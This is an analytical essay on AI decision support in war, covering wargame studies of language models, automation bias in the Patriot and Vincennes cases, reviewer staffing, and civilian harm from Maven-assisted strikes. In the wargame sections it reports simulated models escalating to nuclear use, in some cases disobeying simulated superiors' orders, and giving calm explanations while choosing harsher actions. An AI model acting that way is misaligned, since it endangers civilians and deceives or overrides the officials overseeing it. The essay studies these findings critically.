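Suppose software estimates a 20 percent chance that troops massing on the border will attack, and an 80 percent chance that they are on exercise. The government can mobilise or wait. If L is the harm from being caught unprepared and C the harm from mobilising against a mere exercise, it should mobilise when 0.2 × L is greater than 0.8 × C, which means L is more than four times C. A minister who thinks L is ten times C would mobilise at any probability above about 9 percent. A colleague who fears that mobilising could itself start the war might consider the two mistakes equally bad, and would wait unless the probability exceeded 50 percent. Both accept the software's estimate,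 and a more accurate one would end their dispute only if it was below about 9 percent or above 50.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that armed forces that adopt AI will tend to become more complex, because they have to manage data and judgement for many kinds of decision. They also argue that opponents will target that data and judgement. They therefore expect uncertain, quarrelsome conflicts instead of rapid robotic wars. In the subtitle of an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they describe human judgement as both "an organizational strength and a strategic liability".

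Newer language models can propose aims, weigh consequences and defend a choice. This looks a lot like judgement, so one objection is that they do more than predict. In effect, though, they predict what a thoughtful person would decide, and somebody still has to choose whose judgement they should imitate. Experiments have also shown that a model's choices can change with the language in which it reasons.

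Simulation might also make up for the missing cases, as it did in Go, where programs surpassed the best human players partly by playing against themselves. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Whoever builds a crisis simulator has to decide how much a concession harms the side that makes it and what counts as victory, so the code would still contain the disputed judgements.

Critics can add that leaders misread opponents and make poor decisions when tired. An AI adviser only needs to do better than those leaders, and human judgement doesn't improve as it becomes more important.

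The most damaging objection is that, even if the whole argument is correct, an organisation can supply less judgement as judgement becomes more valuable. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name needed to judge carefully, but their procedure left them almost no time to do so.

### Simulated crises in 2024 and 2025

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which researchers tested the judgement of language models by having them act as governments. In each simulation, one model controlled eight nations that interacted for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ten times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 simulations. They scored actions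 for escalation, from −2 for those such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear ones. All five models escalated, often without a predictable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback escalated the most.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a wargame in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated such teams, with 80 games for each set-up. The study compared how often the experts and the models chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequency on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

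This study found mixed evidence on whether models are more aggressive than experts, though people often cite it as proof that they are. In the first move, the simulated teams chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let an AI weapon pick targets. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Their discussions also had a "farcical harmony", and software that cannot reproduce disagreement among advisers is a poor substitute for a group of them.

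Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, consider the alarm premature. They repeated the neutral scenario from the 14-day game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each variation ten times. The average escalation score in the original games was 6.37. Nearly eliminating randomness in the model's output lowered it to 3.33. Asking the model to write down ways to calm the situation before it acted lowered it to 2.76, a drop of 57 percent. Nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten original games to none.

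These are large effects for changes that take a minute to make. But a user who wants a tougher adviser can change the prompt just as easily. The score also does not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims, so a model that always advised surrender would do well on it.

More capable models may not be safer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices. Some models disobeyed their simulated superiors' orders by launching nuclear strikes.

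*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested how often seven language models recommended the more forceful options in 400 scenarios. Swapping the countries' names in these scenarios produced 66,473 questions. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended the more forceful options significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended more escalation to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia.

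### Payne's nuclear crises

In the best-known experiment of 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960 (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the main measure was how far each side escalated.

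At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. Its median peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, where 450 marks tactical nuclear use. Testing the model only in open-ended games would have made it look safe. However, only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

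The models showed some skill at predicting their opponents' actions. In open-ended games, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on the same scale. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further than announced in 60 to 70 percent of its more forceful moves.

The rules of the game favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding therefore meant losing territory, while the simulation included no grief or domestic outrage after a nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. Human players might also have escalated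 under these rules, but Payne did not test any.

### How the question changes the advice

Four other experiments from 2026 give a broader picture. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with groups of business students in classroom exercises. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) examined the dispute over Greenland. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) varied the language of the prompt. The largest of the four, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as crises.

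| Study | Models | Scenario | Size | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solopova and colleagues | 6 | Arctic, Taiwan, Middle East and a US wildfire | 63 choices in round one, 45 in round two | Share of choices that match the students' |
| Adl and Williams | 8 | The United States presses Denmark over Greenland | 3,604 games | How often players escalate |
| Touchent | 9 | A nuclear power faces a defenceless rival | 30 runs per condition, 3,240 in the main test | Share of runs that recommend a launch |
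| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | 151 situations, half of them crises | About 380,000 answers | In crises, share that recommend nuclear threats or use |

The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 percent of the time. By the second round, the models predicted human choices hardly better than chance. Their explanations were mostly about stability and de-escalation, even though the actions they chose became significantly more severe. An official who read only the explanations could underestimate how severe the recommended actions were.

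In the Greenland games, all eight models escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed Greenland's right to self-determination returned escalation to near its original level. A staff officer who drafts the briefing can thus influence a model's recommendation without intending to.

In Touchent's test, a nuclear launch always guaranteed victory and the rival could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians and told the model that its leaders expected it to win. Where neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese ones. GPT-5.2 recommended one in at least 93 percent of runs in every language. To separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the reasoning language, Touchent used a scenario in which Claude's side was already winning. With an English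 prompt, Claude recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. It raised moral concerns more often when reasoning in Japanese, perhaps because Japanese texts about nuclear weapons dwell on their victims.

Those launch rates are weak evidence of how readily a real adviser would recommend a strike. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use.

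Answers also varied when nothing in the situation changed. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons most often to North Korea, in 31 percent of answers, and least often to the United States, in about 10 percent. In the 2025 benchmark, models gave the most forceful advice to the Americans and the British. That benchmark used different questions and older models, so a user cannot assume that a known bias will persist in the next version.

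Actual nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers in crises, which seems to contradict Payne's result. Repeated decisions explain part of the difference. Games in his tournament averaged nearly 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one use (1 − 0.98³¹). For 95 percent of games to include one, the chance would have to be about 9 percent per decision. The reward for escalation and the pressure of earlier moves could account for the rest of the difference.

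### From a simulated leader to a real adviser

The share of simulated war games that end in nuclear war doesn't measure the risk of a president using a language model as an adviser. In the games, the model plays the leader, and any strike it chooses happens. A president who gets a recommendation from a model can ask for its reasons, consult others and refuse.

Multiple-choice tests also exclude much of what good advisers do, such as asking for more information or suggesting a private message to the other side. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the options in a small check, the models did so in 40 of 136 answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions.

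Instability in the model's answers is the problem that carries over to advice. An official who asks once gets one fluent answer and cannot tell that two more attempts would have produced the opposite. Asking ten times, with the countries swapped and the deadline removed, takes almost no effort and would expose much of this instability, though it would not show which answer is right.

None of these experiments compared experts who had a model's advice with experts who did not, and the DASH 3 results also lack this comparison. The advice could matter even if leaders rarely follow it, for example by making a nuclear threat seem like a normal option.

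Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, surveyed officers at two American war colleges and found that their trust in an AI system depended on its technical features, its perceived effectiveness and how its use was overseen. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) summarises his work, some of it with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, as showing that military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding" of its appropriate use and oversight. These surveys give some idea of how officers might receive AI advice, but officers may act differently under pressure, and automation bias can affect people who consider themselves cautious.

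### Strategic uses in the United States and China

In 2023, the US Department of Defense was testing five language models for military planning in a simulated conflict, according to a Bloomberg report that Rivera and colleagues cite. They add that Palantir and Scale AI were developing decision systems based on such models for the government. Scale AI also co-wrote both benchmarks by Jensen's team, so it helps to test a kind of product it sells. Elbaum and Panter describe tools under development to help senior officials imagine scenarios and draft options.

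In the best-documented use at high command level, US Central Command relied on Maven during the war with Iran, according to press reports that Kahn and colleagues cite. This more limited use sped up decisions about targets in a war that political leaders had already chosen to fight. No public evidence shows that a language model shaped the choice to go to war.

Less is known about China. A February 2026 CSET study of Chinese military procurement found that the armed forces were asking suppliers for AI decision-support software. Such requests show what a military wants, but many projects fail or arrive late, and a purchase does not show that commanders rely on the product.

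In 2024 Reuters reported on a Chinese research paper describing ChatBIT, a model that researchers at institutions including the Academy of Military Science had built from an early version of Meta's Llama. They had trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer questions and support operational decisions. It is unclear from the paper whether ChatBIT had been put into service. The same year, the South China Morning Post described an "AI commander" at a college of China's National Defence University, which was confined to the laboratory and played the supreme commander in computer war games. Both China and the United States may have more advanced systems that they keep secret.

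### Faster crises and calmer ones

Suppose two governments each take 12 hours to assess the other's latest move and respond. If a diplomat needs a day to get an answer from the other capital, the governments make two moves in that time. If software cuts each response time to one hour, they make 24, and the answer is out of date when it arrives.

Each side also has to consider how fast the other has become. A government that believes its opponent can decide on a strike within an hour has less reason to wait for a second report, because waiting could mean being hit first. The opponent reasons in the same way, so both can start acting on weaker evidence even if neither wants a war.

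Time also helps governments recognise accidents. In 86 percent of Payne's games, at least one action escalated by accident. The side that took the action knew this, but its opponent saw only the action. In a real crisis, a leader can telephone and explain if the other side has not already responded. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy had six days between learning of the Soviet missiles and announcing a blockade. Several of his advisers had at first favoured an air strike. Elbaum and Panter, who support using language models, also note that leaders in a crisis may need to slow things down.

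Faster analysis can give leaders more time to decide instead of speeding up the decision. If a government has 60 minutes to respond to a warning and software cuts the assessment from 40 minutes to 10, its leaders gain 30 minutes to think. They keep that time only if nobody uses it to set an earlier deadline.

Better information can also calm a crisis directly. Take the two ministers who disagreed about mobilising when the chance of an attack was 20 percent. Software then searches satellite images and finds no field hospitals near the border. Suppose that this is the case in 80 percent of exercises but only 10 percent of preparations for a real attack. The probability of an attack falls to about 3 percent:

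(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.03

That is below the 9 percent at which the more worried minister would mobilise, so both now prefer to wait. Sharing the images with the other side could reassure it as well.

The same satellites can make a crisis more dangerous if they also find the neighbour's missile launchers. A government that knows where all the launchers are may be tempted to destroy them, and a neighbour that suspects this may fire its missiles before it loses them. An attacker who knows what the software looks for can also make the reassuring estimate wrong by hiding the field hospitals, so that the software fails to find them as often before an attack as during an exercise. The true probability of an attack would then still be 20 percent, but the software would report 3 percent.

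## How people weigh a machine's recommendation

Advice from software changes a decision only if somebody relies on it. People can rely on it too much, which is called automation bias, or reject it even when it is good, which is called algorithm aversion.

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a timber lorry that the software has labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses something, such as a launcher in surveillance footage, because the software did not flag it. An army may discover an error of commission when it examines the wreck, but it may never learn of an omission because nobody has a reason to go back to the footage.

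Better software does not necessarily reduce the bias. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to check the next one closely.

Someone who has learned to spot bad advice may still reject good advice. If an analyst wrongly dismisses a launcher flagged by the machine, that launcher can fire the same night.

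### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one destroyed a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. In early April, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody died in that attack, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024).

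Patriot's software had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, examined the shootdowns at the request of the general in charge of Patriot training. His *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) counts 11 engagements by US batteries, two of which (18 percent) hit friendly aircraft. Ding's figure of 25 percent also includes the F-16 incident.

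The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared nine missile engagements with about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Two friendly aircraft were shot down, only one per 20,500 flights. But so few real missiles appeared that nearly one launch in five was a mistake.

The Board found several failures besides those in the software. The radio system that should have identified friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries had weak links to other units, so a crew could not easily compare what it saw with what others saw. Patriot ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust it. According to the British inquiry, which Ding quotes, the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide.

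Hawley describes the operators' behaviour as automation bias but traces it to the organisation. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, yet the training courses never covered this. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills", and units often put inexperienced people in key posts. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic.

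A human in the loop did not prevent all of these mistakes. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which Kahn co-wrote in 2024, reports that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army introduced measures to put people firmly in control, according to Breaking Defense, but a battery still shot down the F/A-18.

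Better training might have led crews to question the Patriot software more, but it could not have fixed the software. When several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks, a fault that Ding links to the loss of the F/A-18. With no second source and a minute to act, a crew may reasonably believe a false track on its screen. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the Tornado shootdown, although other systems might have prevented it. The Patriot case is therefore stronger evidence that the army relied too much on automation than that its operators were careless.

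### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship, but it was climbing, and the ship's Aegis combat system had measured its altitude correctly.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes how the crew of *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for an F-14. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. An operator's equipment picked up an identification code associated with Iranian F-14s a single time. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the equipment's search area, which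 had to be moved by hand, over the airfield. The operator announced an F-14, and only one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial.

Later, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending. The captain's adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown a climb. He later said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain was busy with the gunboats and relied on the adviser. About seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire, and the captain had less than a minute to make the final choice.

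CSET and Kahn et al. both state that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew did not accept this. The inquiry contradicts them: it found the sensor data accurate, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in his endorsement that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The case is a poor example of algorithm aversion because Aegis gave the crew no identification to reject. The crew relied on one another's spoken reports instead of a correct measurement. Their first mistake began with too much trust in a signal from a machine.

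The medical experts who assisted the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack perceive the data in a way that fits that expectation. Ding gives more weight to the displays. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work this out in their heads by comparing altitudes from different moments. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show it. Aegis may also have changed the airliner's track number without alerting anyone and given the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. If so, a crew member who looked up the old number would have read the American aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

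Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. The chairman thought a correct report would probably not have changed the captain's decision. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last false report "may have been pivotal".

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Accident inquiries cannot show how often people accept bad advice, because nobody investigates thousands of ordinary decisions. Kahn and colleagues measured this in an experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger with some university education.

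Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. Participants answered first, and in most rounds they then received advice that the survey attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

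The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against the guide.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted probability of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted figures are higher mainly because they count only trials with wrong advice, about half of the total. They also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The two groups differed slightly in how often they rejected correct advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kahn and colleagues had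 expected less aversion among the cadets, and concluded that the two biases may need different remedies.

The number of trials casts doubt on the aversion figures. According to the paper, the analysis kept only trials in which the AI's advice contradicted the participant's first answer, which should remove about half of them. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, which gives about 524 trials before filtering (236 × 5 × 4/9), almost the same as the 516 analysed. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed. A cadet who kept a correct answer in those trials would be counted as rejecting correct advice, so the true rate of aversion is uncertain.

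Cadets also paid attention to the adviser's reliability. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when testing was incomplete. The public's rates were nearly the same in both conditions, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to the cadets.

Military education may explain these results, but the experiment cannot separate it from other differences between the groups. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing loses little by following an adviser. The gap in results remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many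 people first used AI chatbots in between. Fewer than half of the cadets invited by the course director completed the survey.

The participants were also cadets rather than commanders, with no exhausted staff around them, no superior waiting for an answer and no lives at stake. The experiment did not test errors of omission, such as an officer failing to notice a launcher that the software had missed, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

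### Knowing a little about AI

The public sample came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults in the same nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published in a journal in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) expected people who know a little about AI to trust it most, because beginners would be wary of it and experts would know its limits.

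People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. This rose to 25 percent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 percent at the top. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who had failed every practice round changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores.

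Half of the advice was correct, so the fall in changed answers from 25 to 16 percent could mean that experts avoided more bad advice, ignored more good advice, or both. There is also little data at the top of the scale, as only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. Even so, the pattern suggests that short introductory courses could move soldiers from wariness to overconfidence if they teach what the software can do but not how it fails.

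### How many people does a proper review take?

Knowledge helps little if nobody has time to use it. The staff needed for a review follows from a simple formula:

reviewers needed = targets × minutes each / minutes available

For 1,000 targets in 24 hours at 30 minutes each, this gives 1,000 × 30 / 1,440 = 20.8, so 21 people would have to work without pause. The opening of the war with Iran in 2026 had roughly this pace. More realistic assumptions change the number considerably:

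| Assumption | Calculation | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Each person can do six hours of careful work a day | 1,000 × 30 / 360 | 84 |
| The same, with two people reviewing every target | 1,000 × 60 / 360 | 167 |
| Six hours a day, but 700 targets need only a five-minute recheck | (700 × 5 + 300 × 30) / 360 | 35 |
| 200 targets arrive at once and need answers within an hour | 200 × 30 / 60 | 100 |

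Staff may have reviewed many targets months or years before a war, so a high number of strikes in one day does not prove that nobody examined the targets properly. But an earlier review helps only if its facts are still correct, which is why the recheck matters. Five minutes may not be enough to discover that a barracks has become a clinic.

The formula also gives the review time available for each target. If a headquarters has ten reviewers who each work six careful hours, it has 3.6 minutes for each of the 1,000 targets (10 × 360 / 1,000). A commander who knows the number of staff and targets can calculate this before the operation starts, and either add people or approve fewer strikes.

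### Which remedies are likely to work?

One remedy for automation bias is to have people make a judgement before they see the advice. Both experiments did this with every participant, so they may understate the bias in systems that mark a possible target before an analyst has looked. Neither had a group that saw the advice first, so they do not measure how much the remedy helps. An analyst can judge one truck before seeing the software's label, but the remedy is impractical for a week of footage, which analysts use the software to avoid searching themselves.

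Showing uncertainty and the age of data gives people a reason to doubt particular advice. The cadets' response to incomplete testing suggests that trained users can use such information, but the public's lack of response suggests that a label alone may have little effect. A confidence score can also be wrong, and Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding increased misplaced trust. A display should therefore show facts that people can act on, such as "use last confirmed nine years ago". After the *Vincennes* disaster, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs similarly recommended examining a display that would show the words "ascending" or "descending".

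A second reviewer helps most if neither reviewer knows what the other decided. Suppose that each wrongly approves 10 percent of bad proposals. If they judge independently, both approve only 1 percent. If the second sees the first one's approval, repeats it half of the time and judges independently otherwise, 5.5 percent get through (10% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)). On *Vincennes*, three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but the inquiry could not establish that they had reached this view independently. Requiring two approvals reduces automation bias but also blocks more good proposals, so more targets may be missed.

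Some evidence supports training, mainly from failures. After 2003 the Defense Science Board recommended exercises with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises", according to Hawley. Such exercises could include false labels and unflagged targets, which would also let trainers measure the omissions that the West Point experiment left out. Analysts may see real errors too rarely to learn much from them. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, an analyst who reviews 50 a day sees a wrong one about every 20 days. CSET recommends formal qualification standards for users, with new qualifications where the technology requires them. No published experiment has tested the same officers before and after such training.

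Reviewing doubtful cases more slowly need not take more staff. If 900 clear targets get 15 minutes each and 100 doubtful ones get two hours, the total is 25,500 minutes, or 18 people working without pause for a day instead of 21. But if software decides which cases are doubtful, a case it wrongly scores as clear will go into the quick queue. Old data, nearby civilians or disagreement between sensors should therefore send a case to the slow queue whatever the software's score. A Patriot crew with a missile a minute away has no time for a slow review, so its safeguards must be in place before the alarm.

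*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that design choices largely determine whether meaningful oversight is possible once a system is in use, so reviews should come before the contract. Ding's account of Aegis and Patriot supports this, since in both cases the armed service received a design that was hard to change. The argument is weaker for software that its makers update every few weeks. The soldiers who developed Maven switched off algorithms that had become less accurate, which they could do because they controlled the settings and had engineers beside them.

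### What makes approval a decision

A person's approval is a real decision only if four conditions hold, all of which an army can check.

The person weighing a recommendation needs time to examine the case and ask at least one question. They need information beyond the recommendation, such as the original video, the age of each important fact and the alternatives the software discarded. They need to be able to recognise a mistake, which includes knowing how this software tends to fail. They must also be free to refuse without proving that the machine is wrong.

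People need more than the freedom to refuse a recommendation. The captain of *Vincennes* had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, and his adviser urged him to, but he waited because the electronic evidence was incomplete. When the aircraft was about 10 miles away, he had almost no time left and still had false information. In the Patriot units, the pressure to fire came from an organisational culture that Hawley summarises as "trusting the system without question". Operators also risked losing the whole battery if they held fire against a real missile.

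Records can show whether staff use their freedom to refuse a program's proposals. If an audit finds that 90 percent of the proposals are sound, about 100 of every 1,000 are bad. A headquarters that refused only 10 of 1,000 must have approved at least about 90 bad ones, even if a person signed every one. A higher refusal rate would not prove that the staff refused the right proposals, so the audit also has to examine a sample of approvals and refusals. The auditors should judge each case before they see what the software proposed, or they may make the same mistakes as the staff.

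## What happened in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

Experiments show how people treat a machine's advice, but not whether more or fewer civilians die when an army follows it. Most of the public evidence on that comes from three wars. In Somalia, software marked people and vehicles in drone video. In Gaza, it proposed people and buildings to attack. In Iran, it helped a large headquarters find, rank and assign thousands of targets.

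### Somalia before and after Maven

US forces in Somalia began using Project Maven's recognition software at Baledogle air base in December 2017, according to Manson's book. Developers had trained the software on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. People decided whether to attack what it marked. Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

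*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before that date with the two years after it, using records from Airwars, a British group that documents civilian casualties. The Intercept also published the analysis, as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The first three rows below come from a summary, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row follows from them.

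| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The greater number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

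The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in four even if nothing had changed.

Looser rules are a strong alternative explanation for the rise in strikes. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. The new rules came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes some strikes under them. Comparing only those nine months with the following two years would keep the rules roughly constant, but it would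 leave even fewer strikes to count.

Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the deaths, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. She concludes only that no evidence shows that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is right, but the same figures don't show that AI increased harm. One would expect more strikes from a program meant to find more targets. However, more than half of the software's detections in its first Somali trials were wrong, and nobody outside the military knows how many strikes began with one of its detections.

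The number of deaths is also uncertain. New America, a Washington research institute, counted 6 to 31 civilians killed in 219 strikes during Trump's whole first term, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025). Airwars' minimum for two of those four years is more than twice New America's maximum. Airwars' own figures also differ. The American news site Common Dreams gives its overall range for Somalia as 92 to 167, but the minimums for Shabibi's two periods add up to 104. The two sets of figures are probably based on different standards of evidence.

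The article in The Intercept contains no Pentagon response. Palantir replied that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but did not address the Somali figures. US Africa Command has long disputed such counts. In 2019 it said 110 strikes had killed 800 "terrorists", but an Amnesty International official told The Intercept (2019) that it was not plausible that all the dead were fighters. A Pentagon inquiry accepted that a 2018 strike had killed a woman and a child, but found that the people involved had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023).

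A similar study of the present campaign would be harder. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December, but had stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025.

### Two strikes in Syria and Iraq

Unlike totals, individual cases can show how a detection leads to a death. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in Syria. Most of their surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle on a nearby road that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, known as Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers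 on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is true, these men came under attack because the software correctly found a vehicle that people had overlooked. Better detection saves civilians only if the people who receive the alert can also tell a civilian from a fighter.

The second case shows how little the military itself may know. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify threats. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing near a parked car. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

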